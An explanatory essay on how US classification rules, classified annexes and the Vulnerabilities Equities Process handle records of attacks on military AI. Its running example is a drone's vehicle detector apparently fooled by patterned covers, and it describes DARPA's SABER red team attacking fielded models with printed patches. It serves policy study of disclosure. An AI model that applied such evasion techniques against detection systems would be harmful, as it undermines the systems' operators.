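Four years later the center's successor was writing a guide for large language models. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024) quotes Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the work, on one concern behind it, that a language model can combine scattered unclassified facts, from maintenance manuals for example, to reveal where a unit will be and when. That concern is about what an AI system might reveal, but the analyst needs to know what he may disclose about a detector that an enemy has deceived. It is unclear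 whether the Pentagon issued that guide or has any department-wide guide for AI. The 2025 manual mentions AI once in its questions about vulnerabilities, and that question is also about AI that aggregates data.

At least one program that deliberately attacks military AI has its own classification guide. In that program, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, is assembling a red team to attack the trained models on an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* says the team is needed because nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, which left the risks to AI on the battlefield largely unknown. The team's methods include placing printed patches in the scene, which closely resemble the patterned covers.

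According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the program runs at the Secret level, participants in the field tests need at least a Secret clearance, and techniques classified above Secret are out of scope. Much of the research between tests can probably be unclassified, but DARPA must review and approve any publication before a researcher submits it. Some of the best American evidence on attacks like the covers may therefore come from a program whose results are secret by default. That evidence will be better than the analyst's, but testers outside the program may find it just as hard to get.

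The analyst would probably turn to the guide for his drone. The guide may predate the drone's trained model and have rows for altitude, range and camera resolution but none for detection rates. He would then have to choose the nearest row, perhaps "sensor performance" or "vulnerabilities", and the two could carry different classification levels. If no row seemed to fit, he could treat the record as classified for the time being and send it to an agency with the proper authority. Because that agency would have 30 days to decide, most people in combat would choose the nearest row instead.

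### The record, field by field

Suppose that the drone's guide is recent and does cover the detector. The markings below are invented, but they follow the manual's questions.

| Field | What the enemy would gain | Plausible marking |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicles carried patterned covers | Almost nothing about the covers; with place and date, proof that a drone saw them | Unclassified without place and date |
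| How the covers seem to work | A clue about which features to keep or improve | Confidential as a suspicion, Secret once a trial confirms it |
| Vehicle detector version 4.2 | A particular model to capture, copy and test against | Controlled unclassified |
| Detection fell from 90% to 55% | Confirmation that the covers work, and roughly how well | Secret |
| Frame-by-frame review and later flights | A reason to move vehicles before the drone comes back | Unclassified in general terms, Confidential with flight times |

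The row on how the covers work is sensitive mainly because of what a later trial might add to it. So far the unit has only a suspicion. If a trial showed that one repeated shape in the pattern caused most of the misses, an enemy who learned this could print that shape larger and drop the rest. A tester would want the same detail for the same reason, so a public account that helped testers would probably help the enemy too.

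The detector's version is less revealing than it looks, because an enemy who has shot down a few drones may already know it. The analyst noticed the misses by watching a video again, which is a conventional method, and the manual says that intelligence from a conventional source or method normally doesn't need to be classified to protect that source or method. If an informant in the enemy's workshops had told the unit to look for covers, however, a single line about him could put his life at risk and might need a higher marking than everything else in the record.

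A document takes the classification level of its most sensitive part, so the percentage alone makes the entire record Secret. The analyst then has to store it on a Secret network, where a tester without access will not find even the line saying that covers exist. To limit this, the order requires authors to mark each portion separately so that a later reader can extract the unclassified lines. If the analyst marks only the top of the record "Secret", someone who wants to quote the harmless line has to ask him or a classification authority, and may well not bother.

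Harmless lines can also become secret in combination. A company brochure might say that version 4.2 flies on this type of drone, a press release might place the drone in a particular sector, and a soldier's photograph might show covered trucks there. From these facts together, the enemy can learn where to try out covers against that version. The order allows officials to classify such a compilation if it reveals something that the separate items do not. Under the manual, they should not classify a collection merely because it is large. A catalog is itself a compilation, so ten case studies, each acceptable alone, might together show which kind of sensor American forces keep having trouble with.

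### Telling the enemy what worked

The case for keeping the percentage secret is better than it may seem. The enemy knows that he put covers on his trucks, but he will find it surprisingly hard to learn from his own losses whether they helped. Suppose that strikes destroy one in ten of the vehicles that the detector finds and none of those it misses. Of 120 uncovered vehicles he would expect to lose about 11, and of 120 covered vehicles about 7. The expected gap is 4.2 vehicles, with a standard error of about 4, so luck could easily produce a gap of that size or hide it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, he would need this many vehicles in each group:

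n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.055 × 0.945) / (0.09 − 0.055)² ≈ 860

He would also have to allow for dusk, as the analyst did. One published sentence with the figures 90% and 55% would spare him that work. If he were testing three patterns, he could put the successful one on all his trucks and scrap the other two. Other armies that had never thought of patterned covers could read the same sentence and order some.

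Secrecy is just as useful when a deception fails. An enemy who trusts a cover that doesn't work will park in the open and take fewer other precautions, so an army has reason not to correct him. The army also has to keep quiet consistently, because if officials talked freely about the covers that failed, their silence about the others would reveal that those had worked.

The argument for classification is much weaker when applied to the fact that the covers exist. The enemy designed them and tied them to his own trucks, so classifying their existence keeps nothing from him and leaves the tester unaware of them. Their effect on the detector may also be less secret than the calculation suggests, because he might test the covers on a detector from a captured drone or on a public model trained for the same task. The damage done by publication depends on how much he has already found out. Confirmation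 that the covers work would teach a great deal to an army with forty trial covers, but would change little for one that has bought them for every truck and so has evidently decided that they work.

The manual's table of themes supports roughly this distinction. It calls for classifying information if disclosure would "significantly and demonstrably change an adversary's behavior" in ways that harm national security. It allows products from non-sensitive sources to be unclassified when they cover topics on which the adversary will not change his behaviour. By that standard, a photograph of a covered truck could often be released while the detection rates stayed secret. The photograph would give the tester most of what she needs, because she could print the pattern and measure its effect on her own detector.

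One serious objection to this compromise is that if officials release photographs only of the deceptions that worked, the enemy will soon learn that any deception shown is effective. Officials would have to release the failures and doubtful cases too, in the same neutral wording and without results. Another option is to wait until engineers have fixed the detector. Waiting is safer for the unit that flies it, but a new version may share the old weakness, and other forces may still be using the old version. The tester would also go without the information during the months when it would have been most useful. On balance, there is a strong case for keeping the percentage secret while the detector is in service, but a weak one for hiding the existence and general appearance of the covers.

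### How much over-classification there is

The public evidence shows more about how poorly the Pentagon has maintained its classification guides than about how many documents are classified too highly. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, after the commission on the September 11 attacks found that excessive secrecy kept agencies from sharing what they knew. The act required inspectors general to evaluate their agencies' classification practices twice. The Pentagon's inspector general made 13 recommendations after the first evaluation. By the follow-up in December 2016, the responsible under secretary had fully implemented two and partly implemented the other 11, according to The Black Vault's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information*, a summary on a site that reposts released government records. These figures show slow progress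 on the recommendations but don't measure how often documents are misclassified.

In 2022, auditors examined 50 guides and projected that officials had not consistently maintained 83.7% of the department's 1,501, or about 1,256, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors. A simple random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Since 83.7% of 50 is not a whole number, the auditors evidently weighted their sample, and the true margin will be somewhat different. Even at the low end, officials had not consistently maintained most of the guides. The auditors attributed this to weak oversight by the under secretary's office and incomplete instructions for the central index of guides.

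A neglected guide can lead to both over-classification and under-classification. The DoD Inspector General (2022) warned that over-classification reduces insight into defence programs, and that under-classification can inform attackers about critical systems. The 83.7% is therefore not a rate of over-classification, but it suggests that an analyst looking for a row about his detector would often have opened a guide that nobody had kept up to date.

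The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* drew on 44 components with original classification authority, 11 of which had no applicable classification guides. It reports that the number of guides fell by 15%. Having fewer guides should reduce contradictions between them, but the remaining ones may be no clearer about trained models.

The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report on how easily testers could break into modern weapons, comes closer to the tester's problem. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Cyber Vulnerabilities in DoD Weapons Systems* quotes GAO's finding that the Defense Department faced "difficulties sharing information and lessons about vulnerabilities". The known weaknesses were probably a fraction of the total, because the department had not tested every program and the tests did not reflect the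 full range of threats. GAO's slides, *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity* (2019), list classification and clearances under the heading of information sharing. This supports the view that classification markings hinder sharing even inside the Pentagon, but it does not show that the markings were wrong. An official may properly classify a flaw in one missile, and the engineers of the next may still repeat it because they never learned of it.

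Measuring over-classification directly would require independent reviewers to mark a random sample of documents without seeing the original markings, then count the differences. No published audit appears to have done this for records of attacks on AI systems. Even an audit of a few dozen records would be worthwhile, and the reviewers could publish the error rate without revealing any detectors.

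### Why people mark too high

An analyst who marks a record too low can get into serious trouble. The Pentagon's mandatory training for classifying officials covers the criminal, civil and administrative sanctions for failing to classify information properly or to protect it. In principle, the sanctions for improper classification also apply to marking a record too high. But a leak has a date, a culprit and perhaps casualties, while an unnecessary marking harms a tester in another country who never learns that the record exists. She therefore won't complain, and no one will investigate the analyst who marked it too high.

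Convenience also favours classification. The drone's video may already be on a Secret network, and the analyst will probably write his notes there. If he leaves them at Secret, he has nothing more to do. To produce an unclassified version, he has to separate the fields, consult the guide and get somebody to approve moving the text to another system, all for readers he will never meet. The rule that doubts should favour openness is clear enough, but it does little to counter a tired analyst's fear of being the one who gave something away.

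Congress tried to change the balance in the 2010 act by letting agencies consider accurate classification when they give staff cash awards. The order also requires derivative classifiers to take training every two years, with an emphasis on avoiding over-classification. Neither measure gives the analyst a reason to care about a tester's needs. A line on the report form for what testers could safely be told would probably do more, because he would have to think about their needs while he still remembered the details.

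### Challenging a marking

The order says that people with authorised access to the record are "encouraged and expected" to dispute its classification if they believe in good faith that it is wrong. Agencies must protect them from retribution, offer a review by an impartial official or panel, and tell them that they can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a body of senior officials from several agencies.

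Only someone who already has the record can challenge its classification, which rules out the tester, who has the strongest reason to object. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a document for declassification, but they have to describe it well enough for someone to find it. A request for "reports of covers that fool drones" might succeed if the official handling it were willing to help.

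Appeals are also slow. The panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, according to ISOO, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline for a reply or a final decision. These cases include requests from the public as well as internal challenges, so they do not show how long a dispute over a field report would take, but version 4.2 would very likely be out of service before the panel heard the appeal. An appeal could be more valuable for the precedent it sets. The panel's declassification rulings bind the whole government, and agencies must write them into their guides. A ruling that the existence of an enemy's decoy is not a secret could change how analysts mark many later records. Under the new procedures that ISOO issued in August 2026, the panel's staff are to look for cases of this kind.

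### Controlled unclassified information

After the Secret fields are removed, the rest of the record may still be restricted. The detector's version number, for example, may be controlled unclassified information. The Pentagon manual calls for classification guides to identify controlled items along with classified ones. Even information that an official has fully declassified needs a separate review before release.

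ClearanceJobs' *Inspector General Finds CUI Practices Lacking at DoD* (2023) reports on a 2023 audit by the DoD Inspector General, which found that improper or inconsistent markings on controlled unclassified information (CUI) could "unnecessarily restrict the dissemination of information". They could also raise the risk of unauthorised disclosure, since people who cannot trust a marking may ignore it. The Inspector General asked the under secretary for a process to find and correct systemic discrepancies between components, and the public listing shows that recommendation as open.

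Another open recommendation from the DoD Inspector General concerns two of the limits that an author can add to such a document, "Federal employees only" and "Federal employees and contractors only". For the detector, the narrower limit would keep the analyst's unclassified notes from the company that built the model and from MITRE's staff, who are not federal employees. The wider limit would let the company's engineers read the notes and start on a fix, but ATLAS still could not publish any of them.

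## What goes into a classified annex

After the analyst marks his record, someone has to report the covers to people who aren't allowed to read all of it. Suppose a staff officer is writing an annual report on the drone and wants to include the fall in detection. The Secret figures would make the entire report Secret, so he puts them in a classified annex, sends the annex through secure channels, and publishes the rest. For a report to Congress, the annex usually goes to members of the committees that asked for the report and to their cleared staff. The engineer testing another detector would see only the main text.

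To make a redacted edition, a reviewer removes passages from a single document before release. The black bars show readers where text is missing and roughly how much. An annex leaves no gaps in the main text, so readers may take that text for the full account unless the author mentions the annex. Officials can read a controlled unclassified edition without a clearance, but the public cannot. A catalog editor has a better chance of getting material released from that edition than from an annex, because nobody has found that disclosing it would damage national security.

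### The Pentagon's weapons test reports

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) runs the Pentagon office that judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 and receives a report from the director every year. How much of that report should be public has been disputed for some time. According to Inside Defense, Representative Adam Smith warned in 2018 that the Pentagon planned to give Congress the complete report only as a classified document, and a Pentagon spokeswoman denied that this was the plan.

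Three years later the office did split the report, although the fuller edition was controlled unclassified. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs raising transparency concerns* (2021) quotes Mandy Smithberger of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. She feared that the technical details would move to the restricted edition and leave little of substance in the public one. POGO later obtained and published the restricted edition. According to Inside Defense, it gave more detail on the F-35 fighter's poor performance, including an average availability of 61%, below the Pentagon's goal.

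Nickolas Guertin, then the director, returned to a single public edition in January 2023 but defended the earlier practice of producing two. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes him as saying it had made the office "more transparent with congressional and DOD personnel". He had a point, since an office may write less if it has to publish everything.

Congress had changed the law a month earlier. Title 10 of the U.S. Code now requires a director who sends Congress a classified or controlled unclassified report to also send an unclassified version with no limits on distribution. The older rule required only an unclassified version, so a controlled unclassified one would have satisfied it. The new rule does not require the unrestricted version to keep any particular finding.

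DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is public, but the office also wrote classified reports that year, including its annual assessment of the missile defence system. How much an editor can learn from the public report varies widely by subject:

| Subject | What the public report gives | What an editor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability of weapons in general | 6 of the 12 systems assessed were survivable; the rest fell short mainly because of cyber weaknesses | The problem exists, its type and its rough size |
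| Aegis, a naval air defence system | Unreliable hardware and unstable software in the display system; a separate classified report | The problem exists and its type |
| Cyber incidents on ships | Deficiencies in how crews report and classify them | The problem exists and its type |
| Assessments of AI | One event and three working groups | Testers are working on the subject |
| "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability" | The title of a report to the Senate, marked "Complete" | The report exists |

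The first row is a good model for publishing the size of a problem safely, because a tester can cite "6 of 12" to argue for a bigger budget without helping an enemy pick a target.

The passage on AI is much vaguer. In October 2024 the office's cyber assessors took part in an event at a Navy warfare centre that paired attacking and defending AI tools. They also hosted three working groups on methods for assessing and red-teaming AI. The passage names no system, attack technique or result. A table of the year's activities lists 17 special assessments, and subtracting the other categories leaves one for AI. The public text for 2023 was equally general. DOT&E described speeding up work on methods and tools for assessing AI, in anticipation of its arrival in the military commands.

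An editor cannot tell from this whether the office has secret findings or none at all. There is some evidence for secret findings, since the assessors share the outcomes of special assessments with the organisations that requested them and give classified results from the commands to whoever owns the network or mission. But one event in a year is unlikely to have produced many findings, and the methods were evidently still in development. The office also lost more than half its staff in 2025 and then reduced the number of programs it oversees from 251 to 152, according to POGO. The office could resolve the question in one sentence by saying either that it had no AI findings that year or that it had given its findings to the owners of the systems.

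DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, a chapter of the same annual report, covers the office's work with military intelligence. Its staff researched 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare and wrote 19 reports, which they combined into a compendium for testers and intelligence agencies. They also reviewed a classified threat report on one weapons program to address weaknesses that new technologies such as machine learning introduce. The chapter does not name the program or describe the weaknesses. An editor who learns that the compendium exists can still ask the office for an unclassified summary.

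Guidance on how to test AI may be easier to publish than the test results. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon cybersecurity information centre, outline a guidebook on cyber testing during development. Its appendix on specialised equipment is controlled unclassified, and readers need a government access card to open it. The appendix on AI-enabled systems, planned for August 2025, was to appear separately online, and the slides list no such restriction for it. Evidently, a few sensitive pages were not considered reason enough to restrict the whole guidebook.

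Even a published report can become hard to find. On July 30, 2026, the test office removed the links to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports, though many of the files were still on the site in mid-August for anyone who knew the address. According to POGO, the Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure" for operational security. POGO argues that it appears to break both the reporting law and a law requiring the Pentagon to post such reports online. According to Kurs' *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, officials worried that AI tools could combine scattered public facts to find weaknesses in equipment.

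That worry is reasonable, and it resembles the rule that lets officials classify a compilation. But the enemy had years to copy the reports, so removing the links mostly hinders people who have not yet read them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in a letter that the annual reports help get critical defects fixed before they harm troops (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). A catalog editor who cites a public test report should keep a copy.

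### Presidential directives on AI

President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security had a classified annex. One of the annex's subjects, according to the memorandum's public text, was countering adversaries' use of AI. President Trump replaced that memorandum with one he signed on June 5, 2026, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) explains.

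The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders a classified annex within 90 days, or by September 3, 2026, to address "sensitive national security issues". That phrase would fit almost any annex, so an editor learns even less from it than from the 2024 text. The memorandum does not require the White House to announce that it has issued the annex, so silence after the deadline is not evidence of delay.

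The memorandum's public text defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from degraded performance or lost data in AI systems, whether intentional or not, and it includes "adversarial attacks". The analyst's record would fit this definition even though he cannot prove that the enemy meant to fool the model, because he knows that detection fell.

The term appears nowhere else in the public text, so it creates no duty to report. It may be left over from an earlier draft, or the annex may use it. The memorandum does order a policy with "reporting requirements" for AI in national security systems, and officials could apply the definition there.

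Testers might gain more from two other documents that the memorandum orders, one on baseline security practices for AI and one on standard methods for testing it. Both were due for White House review by October 3, 2026. Officials are to write the test methods "at appropriate classification levels" and publish them "where appropriate", so they could publish all of the methods or none.

### Laws and committee reports

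Congress also writes classified annexes. Intelligence authorisation acts, for example, refer to a classified schedule that sets out what the agencies may spend. The armed services committees attach annexes to the yearly defence authorisation bills, and these can contain instructions as well as funding amounts.

One such instruction led to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025), which covers an evaluation that the Senate Armed Services Committee ordered in its classified annex to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The rest of the title is "Enclosure 11". The report is classified, and the Inspector General offers no redacted version, so an editor can't tell whether it concerns a deceived drone or something unrelated to AI, such as the price of submarine parts. Anyone filing a freedom of information request would have to do so without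 knowing the report's subject.

The report on testing the survivability of AI systems is less opaque. The Senate Armed Services Committee requested it in a committee report, and those are usually public, so an editor can probably read the request even if the response stays with the committee. The request alone suggests that senators doubted whether testers knew how to tell if an AI system would survive an attack.

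When Congress requires a report by law, it can also specify the form. A U.S. Code clause on updates to a defence technology strategy lets the Secretary of Defense choose the form, which "may include classified, unclassified, and publicly releasable formats". The clause isn't about AI, but it shows how much freedom Congress can give, since the Secretary could comply with a wholly classified report. The law on the test office is stricter because it requires an unrestricted version and makes only the restricted one optional. If Congress wants reports on attacks on military AI to reach testers, it should copy the stricter wording and add that the unrestricted version must name the types of attack found.

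### When the annex becomes the default

A classified annex is often the right choice for the staff officer with the covers, who might otherwise have to classify the whole report or leave out the detection rates. The annex lets the committee see how far detection fell and ask what the program office is doing about it, while the public can read the rest of the report.

An annex also makes disputes over the main text too easy to settle. If the program office objects to a sentence about the covers, the officer can end the dispute by offering to move it to the annex. The committee loses nothing, so it has no reason to complain. After a dozen such moves, the main text may contain only the sentences that nobody objected to. An audit of over-classification would not reveal this, because each decision may have been defensible and none required anyone to mark a paragraph wrongly.

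Outsiders can look for signs of this in the public text. A passage on attacks may name no technique, not even a broad class such as evasion or poisoning. An author may be able to reuse the wording the following year by changing only the date. The text may also include a recommendation to "address the identified vulnerabilities" without identifying any. As the test office's passage on AI shows, none of these signs is proof, because an office with nothing to report would write in much the same way.

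Cleared readers, such as committee staff, can make a better check by counting the paragraphs in an annex that are marked unclassified, since each portion of a classified document must carry a marking. If 14 of 40 are marked that way, the author should explain why those 14 are not in the main text. Some may reveal a secret when read together, or make no sense without the paragraphs around them. If the author cannot give a reason for the others, he should move them to the main text.

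A simple remedy is to draft the public part first. An officer who starts with the full account and then cuts it tends to remove whole paragraphs, because that is quicker than rewriting them. If he starts with what an outside tester needs, he has to justify each fact that he holds back. For the covers, he might write:

Some armed forces put patterned covers on their vehicles. Trials of vehicle detectors should include vehicles with these covers, under plain tarpaulins and uncovered, in full daylight and at dusk.

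The public part names a technique and describes a trial the engineer can run, without confirming that the covers worked. The annex would hold the detector's version, the counts, the dates, the sector and the warning that light may explain part of the drop. An editor reading only the public part would learn that the technique exists and what type it is, but not how large its effect was.

The officer should still write this draft on the Secret network and have somebody check it before release, since a person who has just read the full record can easily include a classified detail by mistake. The check takes time, and the program office may object even to these two sentences. But the office would then have to explain which of them would help the enemy, which is harder than asking the officer to move a page of figures to the annex.

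## How the US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw

A congressional committee can learn from a classified annex that a military system has a weakness, but usually only the manufacturer can fix it. Officials may have a reason not to tell the manufacturer, because American forces may want to exploit the same weakness in enemy equipment. For software flaws, the US government handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Its rules are in the 2017 charter *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, which replaced a 2010 policy.

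The charter came out six months after the WannaCry ransomware disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. WannaCry spread through a Windows flaw that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had reportedly used for years. That spring, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, including EternalBlue, which exploited the flaw. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it. The case is a good argument for early disclosure, because a patch issued years before would have reached far more machines, although it would not have protected organisations that failed to install it.

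### Which flaws enter the process

Suppose an Air Force engineer takes apart a captured drone and finds a flaw in its video decoder, which is commercial software. A specially built video file can make the decoder run an attacker's code. American drones and millions of phones and security cameras use the same decoder. US Cyber Command would want to use the flaw to bring down enemy drones, while the Department of Homeland Security would want the manufacturer to fix it. Under the charter, each agency has an equity, or stake, in the decision.

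A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw is newly discovered if the government has learned of it since February 16, 2010, when the first version of the process took effect. It counts as publicly known if the vendor is aware of it or information about it is in the public domain. The decoder flaw qualifies today, but it would stop qualifying if a student reported it to the manufacturer, even if a patch were months away.

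The charter excludes four categories, which are easiest to see on the drone:

- A device that someone has configured badly for the sake of convenience or availability, such as a ground station with its password switched off.
- Misuse of a feature that the device is meant to have, such as a maintenance mode that an intruder uses to change the flight plan.
- Misuse of engineering and configuration tools or scripts to change what the device does.
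- The discovery that a device has no security features by design, such as a video link that was never encrypted.

These exclusions make some sense, since the vendor has made no mistake that a patch would correct. But an enemy can exploit all four, and a tester would want to know about them as much as about the decoder. The charter also leaves out flaws that outside researchers report, or that staff find while responding to an incident, if the intention is to disclose them quickly, since that doesn't require a board's decision.

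A separate, more troubling exception is that agreements with foreign governments or private companies, and the needs of sensitive operations, can restrict what the United States may disclose. A company that sells the government a way into a device can therefore make secrecy a condition of the sale. The FBI faced a similar problem in 2016, before the current charter, when it said it could not submit for review the method it had used to open a dead attacker's iPhone, because it had bought the tool without the rights to the technical details. The details of the exception are in Annex C, which is classified. Outsiders cannot tell how often agencies use the exception or whether the annex limits it.

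### From submission to decision

The Equities Review Board decides whether to disclose a flaw. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, State and the CIA, and it meets monthly, or sooner if something is urgent. A senior White House cybersecurity official directs the process. As secretariat, the NSA receives the submissions, notifies the members and keeps the records. The NSA has an obvious interest in the outcome because it breaks into foreign computers, but it also protects American systems and does not decide alone.

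With invented dates, the decoder flaw would move through the process like this:

| Step | Time limit in the charter | Decoder flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The Air Force submits the flaw with a recommendation | As soon as practicable | Monday, March 2 |
| The secretariat notifies the other agencies | One business day | March 3 |
| Agencies with an equity agree or object | Five business days | March 10 |
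| Agencies that disagree try to reach consensus | Seven business days | March 19 |
| The board decides | No fixed number of days | March 23 |
| If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency tells the vendor | Seven business days, where possible | April 1 |

A month is quick for ten agencies, but the time limits apply mainly to the paperwork between the submission of a flaw and the board's decision. The engineer's office could study the flaw for much longer than a month before submitting it, and the board has no fixed deadline for deciding.

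If the board cannot agree, its members vote. An agency with a stake in the decision can contest the result, which sends the dispute to the National Security Council's usual process for settling disagreements between departments. If the government keeps the flaw secret, the board must review it every year until it is disclosed, becomes public or stops mattering for some other reason.

The default is to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. A public annex lists what the members should consider. On the defensive side, they ask how widely the product is used, how likely an opponent is to find the flaw, and how much damage the opponent could do with it. They also ask whether enough people would install a patch to outweigh the help it gives attackers, who can locate the flaw by comparing the old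 and new versions of the software. On the other side, they ask how useful the flaw is to an operation and whether the agency could get the same result another way. They also consider relations with industry and allies.

The annex has no formula or weights, and it is hard to see how it could. In the decoder case, the millions of exposed phones should count heavily in favour of disclosure. Cyber Command would have to argue that the drones matter enough to leave those phones exposed, and that jamming or shooting at the drones would not be enough.

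### Options between disclosure and secrecy

The government can also send out protective advice without revealing the flaw, which gives the board an option between telling the manufacturer everything and telling it nothing. For example, the government might tell American drone units to accept video files only from approved sources, without saying why. This protects those units with little harm to the operation, but it doesn't protect the phones, and a unit that doesn't know the reason may ignore the advice when it becomes a nuisance.

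The government can also tell other US agencies and allied governments about the flaw at a classified level. An ally that flies the same drone could then protect it, if its technicians have the right clearances and can make the change without the manufacturer. But any ally that learns of the flaw could leak or use it.

Two other options are to limit how American agencies use the flaw, perhaps to a single operation, and to inform the vendor indirectly. An indirect warning lets the vendor fix the decoder without learning that the government found the flaw in a captured drone. Of these options, only the indirect warning could lead to a record in a public catalog, because the vendor may publish one when it releases the patch.

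### What the published figures leave out

A 2019 law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, to report on the process every year. The report is classified except for a public appendix. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is three short paragraphs long. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public through the process. Of these, 29 were initial submissions and 10 were reconsiderations of flaws from earlier years.

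Ten of the flaws disclosed that year, about a quarter of the total, were released after earlier decisions were reconsidered, which suggests that these reviews are more than a formality. Vendors went without information about those flaws until then, possibly for years.

The appendix does not give the number of flaws that agencies submitted or the number they kept, so nobody can calculate a disclosure rate from it. The 29 disclosures would be about 91% of the total if agencies submitted 32 new flaws that year, but 10% if they submitted 290. The 2019 law puts the number submitted, and the number excluded under the exception for agreements and operations, in the classified report, so the congressional intelligence committees can calculate the rate but the public can't. Publishing one more total, without product names, seems unlikely to help an opponent.

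ODNI says the number of disclosed flaws that vendors have patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. This is odd because, under the charter, the agency that discloses a flaw is supposed to follow up with the vendor and alert the secretariat if the vendor is too slow. Perhaps the agencies do follow up and nobody adds up the results. Either way, the government has no count of how often disclosure leads to a patch, even though it weighs the benefit of a patch when deciding whether to disclose.

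### When AI finds the flaws

The board could consider 39 disclosures a year at about three a month, but that pace may no longer hold. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which types they discover. The surge in new CVE records also suggests faster discovery.

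Faster discovery weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret, and a yearly review makes sense only if outsiders are slow to find the same flaw. Suppose outsiders have a 6% chance of finding a given flaw in a year. At the first yearly review, there is a 94% chance that only the government knows about it. If AI tools raise the outsiders' chance to 10% a month, that figure falls to 0.9¹² ≈ 28%, so somebody else would probably know about the flaw by the time the board reviewed it. At a three-month review, it would be 0.9³ ≈ 73%. Both discovery rates are invented, and the real ones surely differ between a popular web browser and an obscure radio.

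The finder may well be a defender who reports the flaw, which leads to a public patch and costs the government a tool. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, plans to shorten the period before it publishes its findings to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). A flaw that the board decided to keep secret in March could be found, reported and published long before the following March.

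Ofonagoro (2026) points out in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that AI could leave governments with fewer software flaws to use. Agencies might respond by arguing harder to keep the remaining flaws secret, or they might decide that a flaw they can use for only a few more months is not worth a dispute with nine other agencies. Their choice probably depends on how easily they can find replacements with their own AI tools.

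*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the United States must change how it keeps software flaws for offensive operations, because AI will discover many more of them. Michael Daniel oversaw the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. He and Healey recall that the NSA itself wanted to disclose some of the flaws it found because they were so dangerous, so a process that treated the agency only as an opponent of disclosure would address the wrong problem. Rapid7, a security company that sells vulnerability management, has also called for an update to the VEP and more investment in public databases of flaws.

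One possible change would be to sort flaws by how easily an opponent could find them. Before asking ten agencies about the decoder, the secretariat could run a publicly available AI model on the same software. If the model found the flaw in an afternoon, an opponent could too, and the government could disclose it without a meeting. If the model found nothing, that would not be a good reason to keep the flaw secret, because the model might succeed next month or with better instructions.

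Disclosing more flaws will help only if vendors can fix them. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, makes this point in *Gold Eagle*, published by Luta Security, the company she founded. She cites a dashboard where the AI company Anthropic tracks flaws it has reported to others. Only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs (about 6%) had been patched by July 2026. Many of the reports may have been recent, so the eventual share could be much higher, but a manufacturer with a long queue of bugs might still take months to get to the decoder flaw.

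### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is the Trump administration's response to this queue and does not mention the VEP. It gave the Treasury 30 days from June 2 to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should come first.

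The administration launched the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had already begun taking in flaws, but did not say how many or name the companies involved. Reports arrive through VINCE, an online system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), software there will analyse and rank the reports before passing them to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, whose staff can arrange disclosure to the vendor. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, officials said a team of government and industry engineers would then help with the fixes. The officials were still building a way to distribute the information without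 leaks.

According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA planned to launch a successor intake system, VINCE-NT, on September 17, 2026, and require all reports meant for CISA to go through it after November 17.

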